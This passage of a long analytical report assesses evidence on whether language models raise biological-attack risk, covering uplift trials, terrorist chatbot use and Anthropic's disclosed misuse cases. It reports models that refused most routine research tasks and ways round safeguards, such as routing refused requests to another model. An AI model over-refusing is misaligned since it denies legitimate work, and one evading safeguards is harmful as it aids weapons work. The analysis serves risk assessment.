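By November 2026, nobody appeared to have published a controlled trial of whether models help experts in the laboratory. Such a trial would need a different measure of success from the one Active Site used, because most experienced molecular biologists can already complete a routine cloning task. A model could hardly raise the share who succeed, but it might still halve the time they take or the number of failed attempts.

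## Weighing the absence of AI-enabled biological attacks

Uplift trials have involved a few hundred people, but the public has been using chatbots since late 2022. By November 2026, nobody appeared to have publicly documented a biological attack that a language model made possible. Some sceptics give this absence more weight than any test score because it concerns the harm itself rather than a proxy. The absence is evidence, but its strength depends on how many attacks we should have expected by then if the models were dangerous.

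### The public record in late 2026

Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own, obtained the materials or released a pathogen. This finding does not cover people who ask a chatbot for advice, which is a more immediate concern. However, Transformer reported in February 2026 that no AI-enabled biological attack of any kind had happened, and nobody appears to have reported one since.

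People have used chatbots to prepare other kinds of violence. In May 2025, a man set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. According to NBC Los Angeles' *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025), records from an AI chat application show that he had researched explosives. In January 2025, officials said that a soldier who blew up a car outside a Las Vegas hotel had used ChatGPT in his planning.

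Militant groups use chatbots too. Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at the University of Cambridge, published a study of the Nigerian group Boko Haram on 10 July 2026 (ASIS International, *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*). She conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members. They told her that the group had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots to plan attacks, fix weapons and design bombs (Premium Times, *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs*). Both of the group's factions have reportedly set up AI units (The Decoder, *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*). Juelich says that people have "significantly underestimated" how widely terrorist groups use AI (HSToday, *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*).

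The interviews are fairly good evidence that militants have adopted chatbots, but not that chatbots have given them any biological capability. None of the uses that Premium Times lists is biological. Juelich also cautions that she can't tell whether AI made the group measurably more effective, because she recorded what former members believed and had no records from the AI companies. Her interviewees were last involved with the group in 2024, according to ADF Magazine, so they could not describe what militants do with the stronger models released since. Boko Haram's insurgency has killed more than 35,000 people, and a group that can kill on that scale with guns and bombs has little obvious reason to turn to biological weapons.

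The public knows much less about biological plots that never led to an attack. Thomas Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, warns that nobody knows how many plots failed, how many the authorities stopped, or how many the plotters abandoned because the work was too difficult. The Greek news site Enikos reported his warning, relaying an analysis by the New York Times.

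### How rare attacks were before chatbots

Biological attacks were already rare before chatbots existed. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen in history. The deadliest in the United States in modern times, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people.

Writers on the subject also often mention the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, but its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway used a chemical weapon. The attack killed 14 people and could have killed hundreds or more, but the cult had not worked out how to release the chemical effectively. Even a group with the motive and the means to make a weapon can fail when it tries to release it.

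The count also depends on what qualifies as an attack. CNN's *Ricin Fast Facts* (2026) lists discoveries of ricin, a plant poison that can't spread from person to person, in letters or mailrooms in 2003, 2004 and 2013. The BayNet's *Foreign National Pleads Guilty To Mailing Ricin To President Trump In 2020* reports that in September 2020 a woman made ricin at home in Quebec and posted it to President Trump and to law enforcement officials in Texas. A sceptic who points to the lack of AI-enabled attacks should therefore say whether a poisoned letter would count, because such cases turn up every few years and an attempt to start an epidemic would be much rarer.

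### What Anthropic disclosed in September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is the most detailed public account of worrying requests to a chatbot. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could help develop biological weapons but could also lead to vaccines or medicines. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

| Work | What the safeguards did | What Claude contributed |
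|---|---|---|
| Grant application to alter a mosquito-borne virus in ways that could make it more dangerous | Blocked all the exchanges about the application | Editorial help with later research documents |
| Planning research on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Confined the researcher to two weak models | Mainly clerical help with analysing data and designing studies |
| Grant application on how relatives of the smallpox virus evade the immune system | Did not block it | A complete draft in about an hour |
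| Building a catalogue of animal venoms and software to optimise them | Let most of it through | Help with both |
| Redesigning toxins by computer for a national research programme | Let most of it through | Help with the research and with progress reports |

The New York Times headline, "Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons", fits the first case best. In the last three, the automatic filter did not stop the work, although Anthropic banned the accounts it found. The company says it designed the filter mainly to keep beginners from getting help with known weapons, and that research on new toxins fell outside that purpose.

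The cases also show less about intent than some of the coverage suggests. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, describes users who attempted "malicious activity". Anthropic uses that phrase for its report as a whole, but says of the biologists, "We do not assert that they intended harm." The first grant application was worrying because it presented the researchers as civilians although the work was to take place at a military institute. In the fifth case, the researcher told Claude to keep descriptions of the toxins vague. A weapons programme could explain this behaviour, but so could ordinary secrecy about military or commercially valuable research.

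Anthropic argues that requests stating a harmful purpose usually come from unsophisticated people, while skilled people make their work look legitimate. Researchers may not know what their work is for. Most of the thousands of scientists in Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme, thought they were doing basic or defensive research. This is a good reason not to clear a project merely because it looks innocent. However, if a skilled weapons scientist would send innocent-looking requests, no one can distinguish that scientist from an honest one from the requests alone.

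All five cases involved working scientists, so they provide almost no evidence about whether Claude could help a beginner. Anthropic also does not claim that Claude enabled any of the scientists to do something they could not otherwise have done. It estimates that the bird flu researcher gained little, partly because the filters had kept the work on weak models. Drafting a grant application in an hour saves a lot of writing, but the applicants would still have to do the experiments. Anthropic does not consider the cases evidence that Claude is contributing to an imminent biological threat.

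The cases are better evidence of demand. Scientists doing risky research wanted the models enough to get access from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. In the first case, Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator of the platform the scientists used was back within days. The platform also used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

Nobody can calculate a rate of misuse from these cases, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and has not said how many suspicious requests it receives. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic says it knows of no other private company that has published evidence of this kind. The lack of similar reports about other chatbots may therefore mean only that their developers have not looked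 or have not published what they found.

Outsiders can't check the account either, because they don't know which institutions were involved. Anthropic also has a position to defend, since it uses the cases to argue that companies should give only vetted users access to the most advanced biological abilities. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, welcomed the monitoring, if the company's account is accurate. He thinks chatbots currently have a relatively limited net effect on biological risk, according to Enikos.

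Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, is more worried about governments. He says in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited biological weapons. If he is right, a state could use language models in a weapons programme for years without attacking anyone, and the record of attacks would not reveal it.

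### The sceptic's argument and the arithmetic

Sceptics have a serious argument in the absence of AI-enabled biological attacks. Chatbots have been available for about four years, and anyone can download an open-weight model and alter it. Violent people have used chatbots, but the known cases involve bombs and guns. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedical science every year, and hardly any of them have attacked anyone with a pathogen. This suggests that a lack of knowledge was never the main thing preventing attacks, and that making knowledge easier to get should not change much. If chatbots had given ordinary people the means to cause an epidemic, we might expect some sign of it by now.

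The strength of this argument depends on the rate of attacks that someone fears. Suppose that attacks happen independently at a constant average rate of *r* a year. The chance of seeing none in *T* years is then e^(−*rT*), which falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3. Zero attacks in *T* years therefore gives a 95% upper bound on the rate of about 3/*T*. Two years without an attack can't exclude a rate of 1.5 attacks a year, which would be far above anything in history.

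The table uses invented rates to show what two years without an attack can and can't establish. The last column is for an observer who at first thinks the row's rate and a rate of 0.1 attacks a year are equally likely, and then sees two years without an attack.

| Invented rate | Chance of two quiet years | Probability of this rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 attacks a year | 67% | 45% |
| 0.5 attacks a year | 37% | 31% |
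| 1 attack a year | 14% | 14% |
| 2 attacks a year | 2% | 2% |

After two years without an attack, a prediction of two attacks a year is almost certainly wrong, but those two years barely help distinguish between rates of 0.1 and 0.2 attacks a year. The chance of seeing no attacks in two years is 82% at the lower rate and 67% at the higher one. If the two rates were considered equally likely beforehand, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to 45% (0.67 / (0.67 + 0.82)). It would take about 29 years without an attack to bring it down to 5%.

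A single attack would change the estimate more than the two years without one do. If one happened in the same period, the probability of the higher rate would rise from 50% to 62%. Both figures assume that one rate or the other is correct, so they illustrate the reasoning and don't estimate the real danger.

Low rates like these are closer to what serious forecasters estimate. Righetti, for example, put the yearly chance of a small group causing an epidemic at 0.15% without a capable model and about 1% with one that had no added safeguards. If an observer initially considers the two figures equally likely, two years without such an epidemic lower the probability of the 1% figure from 50% to 49.6%. Those two years are therefore almost no evidence against his estimate, even though he predicts a more than sixfold increase in risk.

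### What weakens or strengthens the inference

Few people want to carry out a biological attack. David Manheim, who founded a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, told Transformer that most people don't want to commit terrorism because "they're busy". The absence of attacks is therefore reassuring about the overall danger, but it doesn't show how much models help attackers. Suppose five people a year make a serious attempt, and a model raises each one's chance of success from 1% to 4%. The expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.05 to 0.2 a year. Even with the model, there would be about a two-thirds chance of no successful attack in two years, so a fourfold uplift could easily go unnoticed.

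Attacks also take time to prepare. If preparation takes 18 months, only people who began in the first six months of a two-year period could have attacked by the end of it. The useful observation period is then six months instead of two years, which raises the upper bound from 1.5 attacks a year to 6. Few of the beginners in the Active Site trial finished in the time allowed, even with a fully equipped laboratory, and someone working in secret would probably need much longer.

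The authorities may also learn of a case long after it began. In 2011, a coffee can of ricin turned up in a foreclosed house in Ohio, and CNN reports that the former owner admitted to making it ten years earlier. In 2008, a man in Las Vegas had been in hospital with breathing problems for eight days before anyone found ricin in his hotel room. A deliberate release can also be hard to recognise. Anthropic points out that an attack using a virus that already circulates naturally would be difficult to distinguish from an ordinary outbreak. If investigators recognised only half of all attacks, two years without a known attack could not rule out a true rate of 3 a year.

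Governments keep some of what they know secret. Anthropic has said that it has only a limited understanding of who might attack and what abilities they would need, partly because information is restricted. Officials may know of foiled plots that the public has never heard about, or they may know that there have been hardly any, which would support the sceptic's case. Outsiders can't tell which is true.

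Existing safeguards make the absence of attacks harder to interpret. Anthropic has applied stronger safeguards since it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and these may have deterred some people or kept them on weaker models. The absence of attacks is therefore not an argument for removing safeguards. But safeguards probably aren't the whole explanation, since they didn't stop AISI's testers or, apparently, most of the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study.

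The most capable models are also very new. OpenAI's o3, which beat most virologists at written troubleshooting, came out in April 2025, so models at that level have been available for only about a year and a half. Counting from the first version of ChatGPT gives nearly four years without an attack and an upper bound of about 0.75 attacks a year, but the models were much weaker for most of that time. For a model that has been available for six months, the bound is 6 a year. If models keep improving, the rate may be higher in the next two years than in the last two.

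The absence of attacks would be stronger evidence if the record also included failed attempts. If every successful attack came with ten failed attempts, and half of those failures became public, a rate of 0.2 successful attacks a year would produce about two known failures in two years, and a rate of 0.1 would produce about one. Two years with neither an attack nor a known failure would then lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 23%, compared with 45% if only successful attacks were counted. A good public register of failed and foiled attempts would therefore provide much more evidence than another two years without a successful attack. It would have to record whether each person had used a model, because people were making ricin at home before chatbots existed.

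The bombings in Palm Springs and Las Vegas support the sceptic to some extent. Both men used a chatbot and chose explosives, so not thinking to ask one for help cannot be why they avoided biology. They may have judged biology too difficult, too slow or unsuited to what they wanted. Juelich's interviews suggest something similar about Boko Haram. But these cases are very few, and most predate the best current models. They are better evidence of what violent people prefer than of what a determined person could do.

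### Why an incident might not settle the question

After a biological attack, investigators would have to find out who was responsible before they could tell whether a language model had made the difference, and that can take a long time. SecureBio, which ranks real incidents above any test as evidence, points out that the investigations into the anthrax letters and Aum Shinrikyo took years.

Investigators might then find out fairly quickly whether the attacker had used a chatbot. In the Palm Springs case, the authorities described the bomber's chat records within weeks. But an attacker could delete the records, or run an open-weight model on a computer that investigators never find. Even complete chat records would show only the attacker's questions and the model's replies. To learn what the attacker did with the advice, investigators would need something like the laboratory notebooks that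 Rodriguez and colleagues used.

Proof that an attacker used a model would not show that the attack depended on it. NBC Los Angeles reports that the Palm Springs bomber used AI to help plan his attack. He looked up information about explosives with a chatbot, but he might have found the same information with a search engine. The authorities also arrested another man on suspicion of helping to supply him with large amounts of chemicals, which a chatbot could not have provided. His use of AI therefore does not establish whether the attack would have happened without it.

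The woman who mailed ricin in 2020 made it at home more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. If someone did the same thing today and the police found a chatbot on their phone, newspapers would probably call it an AI-enabled biological attack, even though the earlier case shows that a person can do it without a chatbot.

The chance that the model made the difference depends greatly on who the attacker is. Suppose people in a group would each succeed with probability *p* without a model and *q* with one, and that nobody who would succeed without the model would fail with it. Among those who succeed with the model, the share who needed it is then 1 − *p*/*q*. Under Righetti's guesses about an AI coach, that share is 50% for people with doctorates in laboratory biology (1 − 20/40) and about 91% for people with a science or engineering degree (1 − 1/11).

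An attack by someone with little training would therefore be much stronger evidence about the model than an attack by a virologist. But SecureBio thinks the first attackers to use AI will probably be people who were already almost capable of an attack and got a little extra help. It would then be hard to tell whether the model had turned a likely failure into a success or only saved them a few weeks.

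A recent American lawsuit shows how uncertain even a much simpler case can be. Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband* reports that a man alleges ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. His complaint includes screenshots of conversations and describes a handwritten note that listed substances and doses, with a reminder to log out of ChatGPT. Prosecutors charged the wife with attempted murder in 2025 but dropped the case the following April, citing insufficient evidence. The claims remain allegations. OpenAI says it banned the user and gave information to the police. If the case went to trial, the court would have to decide whether anyone was poisoned before deciding whether a chatbot contributed.

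The most persuasive evidence would probably be a detailed record of an untrained person's work, showing, for example, that they failed at one stage for months, received correct advice from a model, changed their method and then succeeded. Investigators could put the same questions to a search engine and to older models to see whether the advice was available elsewhere. They could also ask beginners to attempt a harmless version of the task with and without the model. This would measure how much the model helps such people on average, but investigators still could not be sure what this particular person would have done without it.

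## Arguing from test results to a judgement of threat

A company has to decide whether to release a model before any incident could show how dangerous it is, so it has to rely mainly on tests. No score measures the threat directly, so someone has to argue that the score reflects a real ability, that the ability would help an attacker at a particular stage, and that help at that stage would lead to more harm. People who disagree about biological risk may disagree about only one of these steps, but this is hard to see unless they write out all three.

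The table does this for an invented model.

| Step | Argument | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Science graduates are more likely to cause an epidemic with the model than with internet search alone | Trained virologists may be the greater danger |
| Proxy result | The model outscores 95% of virologists on written troubleshooting questions | It may have seen the questions in training |
| Link from proxy to stage | Graduates could use the model's advice to build a known virus | They may leave out crucial details or follow bad advice |
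| Link from stage to harm | If more people could build a virus, more people would release one | Few may want to, and those who try may fail |

Anyone who makes this argument should also list the remaining doubts, including how well the model's safeguards work and whether an attacker could get the same help from another model.

The link from the proxy to the stage is often the weakest. The invented model's score is similar to o3's, but most beginners who used o3 in the Active Site trial failed to finish. A good trial can replace this link with a measurement, but only for people and tasks like those in the trial.

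Suppose someone is 80% sure that the score reflects a real ability, 80% sure of the first link if it does, and 80% sure of the second link if the first holds. The whole argument then has about a 51% chance of being sound (0.8^3). The claim itself could be more likely than that, because even if the argument fails, the model might still help graduates in a way the argument doesn't mention, such as by finding suppliers.

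In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to put numbers on every step so that all companies could share a minimum threshold. They define risk as *N* × *P* × *H*, where *N* is the number of attempted attacks a year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds at every stage, and *H* is the expected number of casualties if it does. They gave illustrative figures for cyberattacks, though many of the inputs were their own assumptions. For biology, they concluded that the evidence was too limited to support any number, partly because there are no agreed tests for some of the later, more physical stages.

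### How much a score should change the estimate

Bayes' rule gives how far a test result should change someone's estimate that a claim is true. The size of the change depends on how often the same result would occur if the claim were false.

If 20 out of 100 models would give attackers serious help, a model picked at random has a 0.2 probability of being dangerous before any testing. On a hypothetical test, the dangerous models get a high score 95% of the time. The harmless ones get a high score 60% of the time, because a model can know a lot of virology without being much use to a beginner.

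On average, 19 of the 20 dangerous models and 48 of the 80 harmless ones score high. A high score raises the probability that the chosen model is dangerous from 0.2 to 19/67, or 0.28. Only one of the 33 models that score low is dangerous, so a low score reduces the probability to 0.03. A low score is much more informative because dangerous models rarely score low, while harmless models often score high.

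The table shows what happens when the test is less good. All the numbers are invented.

| Test | High score if dangerous | High score if harmless | Probability of danger after a high score | Probability of danger after a low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 95% | 60% | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Saturated test | 95% | 95% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Poor elicitation of dangerous models only | 60% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
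| Poor elicitation of all models | 60% | 40% | 0.27 | 0.14 |

If harmless models score high as often as dangerous ones, a high score is no evidence that a model is dangerous. Poor elicitation can make a low score equally uninformative. In the third row, poor elicitation lowers the scores of only the dangerous models, which could happen if the most capable models also refused the most questions. If it lowers the scores of every model, as in the last row, a low score is still slightly reassuring, but much less so than on the original test.

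Several high scores may be little more informative than one. If three tests like the original were independent, high scores on all three would raise the probability from 0.2 to about 0.5. But if they all measured the same knowledge of virology, a model that did well on one would do well on the others, and the probability would rise only to 0.28, the same as after one high score.

The same reasoning applies to trials. Suppose an observer has reached a probability of 0.28 and then reads about a trial that had a 5% chance of a false alarm and found no significant benefit. If the trial had a 36% chance of detecting the benefit, as the Active Site trial did for a doubling of the odds, the probability would fall only to 0.21. If it had a 90% chance, the probability would fall to 0.04.

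The starting probability matters too. On the original test, a high score moves a sceptic from 0.02 to 0.03 and a worried observer from 0.60 to 0.70. They still disagree, though both have responded correctly to the evidence. Nobody can work out the true figures for a real benchmark without a collection of models already known to be dangerous or harmless. A series of uplift trials would give researchers roughly that.

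### SecureBio's evidence hierarchy

SecureBio sorts evidence about AI and biological risk into four tiers. Theoretical arguments, such as reasoning from the obstacles that past weapons programmes faced, are the lowest tier. Benchmarks and other computer-based tests are second, uplift studies in real laboratories are third, and actual attacks or near misses are the highest. Demonstrations, such as a transcript in which a model gives alarming advice, are not assigned a tier. They can prove that a model can do something, but SecureBio thinks they should illustrate stronger evidence rather than replace it.

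The order of the tiers is sensible, but a good study in one tier can be worth more than a bad study in the tier above. SecureBio says that a study of ten friends working in a rented laboratory for a weekend would produce little more than anecdotes. It also gives more weight to a test in which an agent redesigns a real pathogen's genome than to a multiple-choice quiz on college virology, although both belong to the second tier.

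Even a large trial can mislead. Many search engines and other programs now have AI built in, so people in the control group may get help from a model without intending to, which would narrow the gap between the groups. A trial that finds a benefit for novices also may not persuade an official worried about people with some laboratory experience.

The strongest evidence also becomes available last. SecureBio argues that people will have to act on less certainty than regulators require to approve drugs, because waiting for an attack could be catastrophic.

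### Calibrating cheap tests against occasional trials

SecureBio's "correlates of uplift" are meant to connect benchmarks with trials. Suppose researchers run trials with three models that score 40%, 50% and 60% on a benchmark, and find that the models raise beginners' success rates by 1, 3 and 5 percentage points. Before a model scoring 70% is released, they could predict at almost no cost that it would raise the rate by 7 points.

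In practice, they would struggle to find such a pattern. The Active Site trial measured the difference between its groups to within about eight points either way, so trials of that size could not reliably distinguish an uplift of 1 point from one of 5. It is more practical to compare particular pieces of a model's advice with benchmark questions about the same methods, as SecureBio also suggests, because one trial could provide many such comparisons but only one overall success rate per group.

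The link between test scores and threat could also change as models improve. SecureBio points out that coding agents became popular very quickly once they were good enough for real software work. If the usefulness of biological advice also jumps at some point, predictions based on weaker models will be too low, and nobody knows in advance at what score the jump would happen.

Righetti, who helped run the Active Site trial, proposes in his post for METR that researchers run new trials about twice a year. They could use the results to check the benchmarks that developers run on each model in between. He argues that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model is fairly easy once the participants are there. Benchmarks are also worse value than they seem, because models now surpass experts on most of them within months.

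Adding a model to a trial means either recruiting more people or accepting less precise results. Six trials the size of Active Site's, run every six months, would together include roughly the 440 people per group needed to detect a doubling of the odds, but the participants would have used different models from a three-year period.

A finding that a model helps people should stay useful for longer than a finding that it doesn't. One reader of SecureBio's article commented that if a model clearly helps, its more capable successors presumably do too, so the question becomes whether their safeguards work. After a trial that finds no clear benefit, researchers have to check again whether each new generation of models helps.

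Righetti's proposal works only if a company can still tighten safeguards after a trial gives worrying results, which rules out models with published weights. He thinks a few months of extra risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely, but he excludes cases where the possible harm between trials would be intolerable or the next trial is too far away.

### Asking experts to supply the missing link

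Until there are more trials, someone has to estimate how a test result changes the risk of an epidemic. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has experts make this estimate, as the nuclear power industry does for rare accidents. The experts build a table that matches levels of language-model ability to values in a risk model, such as the chance of getting through a stage. They investigate and discuss the question, then give a best guess with a range, and their answers are combined. The researchers also tried the process with language models in place of the experts.

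This makes the judgement explicit, but not necessarily accurate. A workshop report, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), calls calibration against real outcomes a key unresolved problem. It adds that different groups of human experts give different answers, so there is no reliable human standard for judging simulated experts. A language model trained on the experts' published opinions may also repeat their mistakes.

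The best-known exercise of this kind is *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again under 13 scenarios, each describing something that language models might be able to do by early 2026. The table shows four of the expert medians.

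| Scenario | Median expert estimate of annual risk |
|---|---|
| No special assumption | 0.3% |
| A model matches the best of five teams of virologists on VCT | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with strong safeguards and DNA screening | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row were a ban on publishing the weights of frontier models and measures to stop users from bypassing the models' restrictions. The experts also assumed that the law would require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The experts estimated that together these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the increase in risk. The estimate doesn't show what a single company could achieve alone, since the scenario also required new laws and restrictions on its competitors.

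In the second and third rows, the experts gave a higher figure for access to a model that does well on a written test (1.5%) than for the ability to make a virus (1.25%), even though being able to make a virus is much closer to causing an epidemic. They may have taken a high VCT score as a sign that models would also help trained people. The gap may also be partly noise. Either way, the estimates are better evidence that experts expect more capable models to raise the risk than of how much each ability would raise it.

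The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that o3 had matched the best team on VCT by April 2025. The institute ran its survey before it knew this, and most participants did not expect models to match that team until after 2030.

After o3 had passed the test, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their median estimate of the risk was still 0.3%, well below the 1.5% that people in the first survey had forecast for such a result. The second survey used a slightly broader definition of a disaster and had a different mix of participants, some of whom may not have known about o3's score. Still, a likely explanation is that people in the first survey had imagined such a score arriving along with other abilities. People's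 forecasts for a hypothetical test result may therefore differ from the estimates they would give once it had happened.

Participants in the second survey also predicted the results of the Active Site trial, which allows a rare check on expert judgement. Virologists' median prediction was that 30% of novices would complete the core tasks without models and 40% with them. Superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%, much closer to the actual 6.6% and 5.2%. The virologists' larger error was underestimating how hard the work is for beginners, rather than overestimating how much models would help. The survey included only 17 virologists, so the difference in accuracy between the groups could be partly chance, but it is a reason not to rely on subject experts alone.

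Three months later, 65 of the participants gave new estimates after seeing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimates also moved closer together, perhaps because the trial had settled some disagreements or because participants had conformed after seeing each other's forecasts.

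Parry and colleagues also asked participants to consider a more worrying trial result, in which 25% of novices with models completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of those without. The median estimate of the outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift in the laboratory only slightly more than doubled the estimated risk. One possible explanation is that 0.1 percentage points of the original 0.3% came from people with little training, and the rest from laboratory accidents and more capable attackers. Multiplying only the first part by five gives a total of 0.7%. Participants did not give such a breakdown, but it shows why a ratio from a trial of novices shouldn't be applied to the whole risk.

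Righetti asked six experts and five superforecasters to review his own model, and their combined answers were close to his. Together they estimated the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a small group at 0.1% without a capable AI coach and 0.6% with one. The reviewers' uncertainty grew with each step away from what can be measured. Their typical range spanned a factor of about ten for the number of potential attackers, about a hundred for the chance of an epidemic, and about a thousand for the expected deaths. Some reviewers' ranges did not overlap.

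Agreement between such studies is also weaker support than it looks, because Righetti worked on his own model, the forecasting study and the laboratory trial, and the field is small enough that many of the people in it know one another's arguments.

### Decisions made without proof

Companies have often applied safeguards without evidence that a model had crossed the relevant threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the stricter protections tied to an earlier version of CB-1. Epoch AI quotes Anthropic's reasoning that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible".

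OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, and again the following month about GPT-5. According to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI said that it did "not have definitive evidence" that GPT-5 met its High threshold, but treated the model as High anyway. It did the same with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's biological threshold. That threshold requires additional expected harm on a severe scale, so the two companies could reach different conclusions without either misreading its tests.

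Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.7, also from April 2026, shows how much a judgement of threat can depend on the wording of a threshold. The company continued to treat its models as having reached CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, although it said it was hard to be confident whether any model passes it. For CB-2, the threshold for new weapons, it acknowledged that on a very literal reading many models already give "significant help" to the people the threshold covers. But it argued that this reading did not match the risk it was worried about, and judged that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold. It said it would probably revise the wording.

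The argument is reasonable, since a model that tidies up a weapons scientist's writing has helped without making a catastrophe much more likely. But a company can reinterpret a vague threshold after it has seen the results, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it did so to correct a mistake or because the new reading suited it.

Anthropic's April 2026 policy no longer specifies in advance which test results would cross a threshold. It calls instead for "a compelling argument" that the model does not significantly increase the likelihood of individuals or small teams causing catastrophic harm. This rightly puts the burden of proof on whoever makes that claim, and it avoids tying a decision to a badly chosen number, such as the fivefold increase that novices in an earlier trial may have been unable to reach. But at present, the company itself mostly decides what is compelling.

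It is also unclear whether Anthropic has held CB-2 to the standard it used for Opus 4. Small expert trials, such as the ten-person exercise with Claude Mythos Preview, can't clearly rule out that a substantial minority of specialists would get serious help. Anthropic may have other good reasons for its conclusion, but if being unable to rule out a danger was enough to justify stronger safeguards in 2025, the company should explain why it isn't enough now.

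### The costs of the two mistakes

Whether a company should restrict a model without proof that it is dangerous depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. Suppose that leaving a dangerous model unrestricted does 100 units of harm, while restricting a harmless one does 5. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected harm is 100*p* from leaving it unrestricted and 5(1 − *p*) from restricting it, assuming that the restrictions work. These are equal when *p* is about 0.05, so the company should restrict any model that is more likely than that to be dangerous.

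In the earlier example, a high score raised the probability of danger from 0.2 to 0.28, and a low score reduced it to 0.03. With a threshold of 0.05 for restricting the model, the company should restrict it even before testing. A high score would not change that decision, and only a low score would justify removing the restrictions. This is one reason a test that is poor at proving danger can still be worth running.

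If needless restriction meant a loss of 50 units instead, the break-even point would be one in three. The company should then leave the model unrestricted whatever the test showed, since 0.28 and 0.03 are both below one in three. Stronger evidence, such as a clear benefit in a laboratory trial, might raise the probability to 0.7 or more and change the decision. Two people could therefore agree about every test result and still disagree about release because they assign different losses to needless restriction.

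Righetti estimates that an AI coach that could cross his thresholds would cause about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year if nobody added safeguards, which he equates to a loss of about $100 billion. This figure averages many years in which nothing happens with a few terrible ones, and it is as uncertain as his model.

The harm from restrictions is spread more widely. A filter that blocks a vaccine researcher's question might waste ten minutes, or it might lead a laboratory to stop using the model. Some combinations of model and software have refused most of the routine research tasks that testers gave them, so this harm isn't negligible. SecureBio is right that clearing a dangerous model is a worse mistake than restricting a safe one, but a company that restricts every model that might be dangerous will make the lesser mistake far more often.

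A filter that blocks few legitimate questions does less harm if it proves unnecessary, so a company can justify using it at a lower probability of danger. Righetti compares this approach to requiring seat belts instead of banning cars. He thinks the danger he estimates would justify targeted measures but not an overreaction, and that governments should weigh that danger against other threats to public health, such as natural pandemics.

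He also argues that companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed. Companies' current filters for questions about weapons probably took teams of engineers months to build. A company that begins after a worrying trial would have to delay its release or rely on filters it had barely tested. Using filters early also gives a company time to find out which harmless questions they block.

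### The objection that the evidence is too weak

Peppin and colleagues argued in 2024 that governments and companies were building policy on threat models that nobody had tested properly. Of the four language-model studies they compared, one had no internet-only group and another did not report how many people took part. Three of the four involved the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, so they were less independent than they appeared. Peppin and colleagues also found that AI safety researchers and specialists in biological risk seldom cited each other's work.

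They asked researchers to study the whole chain from idea to release, and to pay more attention to AI models built specifically for biology. They also wanted policymakers to support better threat models and experiments instead of requiring tests of doubtful value. They said that dismissing the danger "would be irresponsible", but they considered it a future risk, not an immediate one.

Parts of this critique are out of date. Researchers now usually compare models with internet search, and Active Site has run a much larger trial than any that existed in 2024. Language models can also operate some specialist biology software, which makes it harder to consider the two kinds of AI separately. But the main complaint is still reasonable. Anterola and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the evidence more than a year and a half later, and participants in the FAS meeting said that natural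 variation in biology and the role of tacit knowledge still make it hard to set a credible baseline.

If small studies can't show that models are dangerous, they may not be able to show that models are safe either. While the evidence is weak, any decision about restrictions involves a judgement about consequences as well as evidence. This is true whether someone wants proof of danger before imposing any restriction or wants restrictions until there is proof of safety.

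Peppin and colleagues' call to study the whole chain also has a practical limit, since researchers would have to test harmless versions of each stage and combine the results using a model like Righetti's. This would still be an improvement, because it would show which stages have no evidence and stop developers from treating six tests of written virology as if they covered six different obstacles.

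### Secrecy and outside checks

The most relevant tests are often the hardest to publish. SecureBio explains that a test should match a specific threat as closely as possible, but that the closer it gets, the more its questions might help an attacker. The developer may then have to keep the whole test private, so the public sees mostly general biology scores. The company's decision may depend on a test of weapons planning that outsiders can't examine, and the two groups could reasonably reach different conclusions about the same model.

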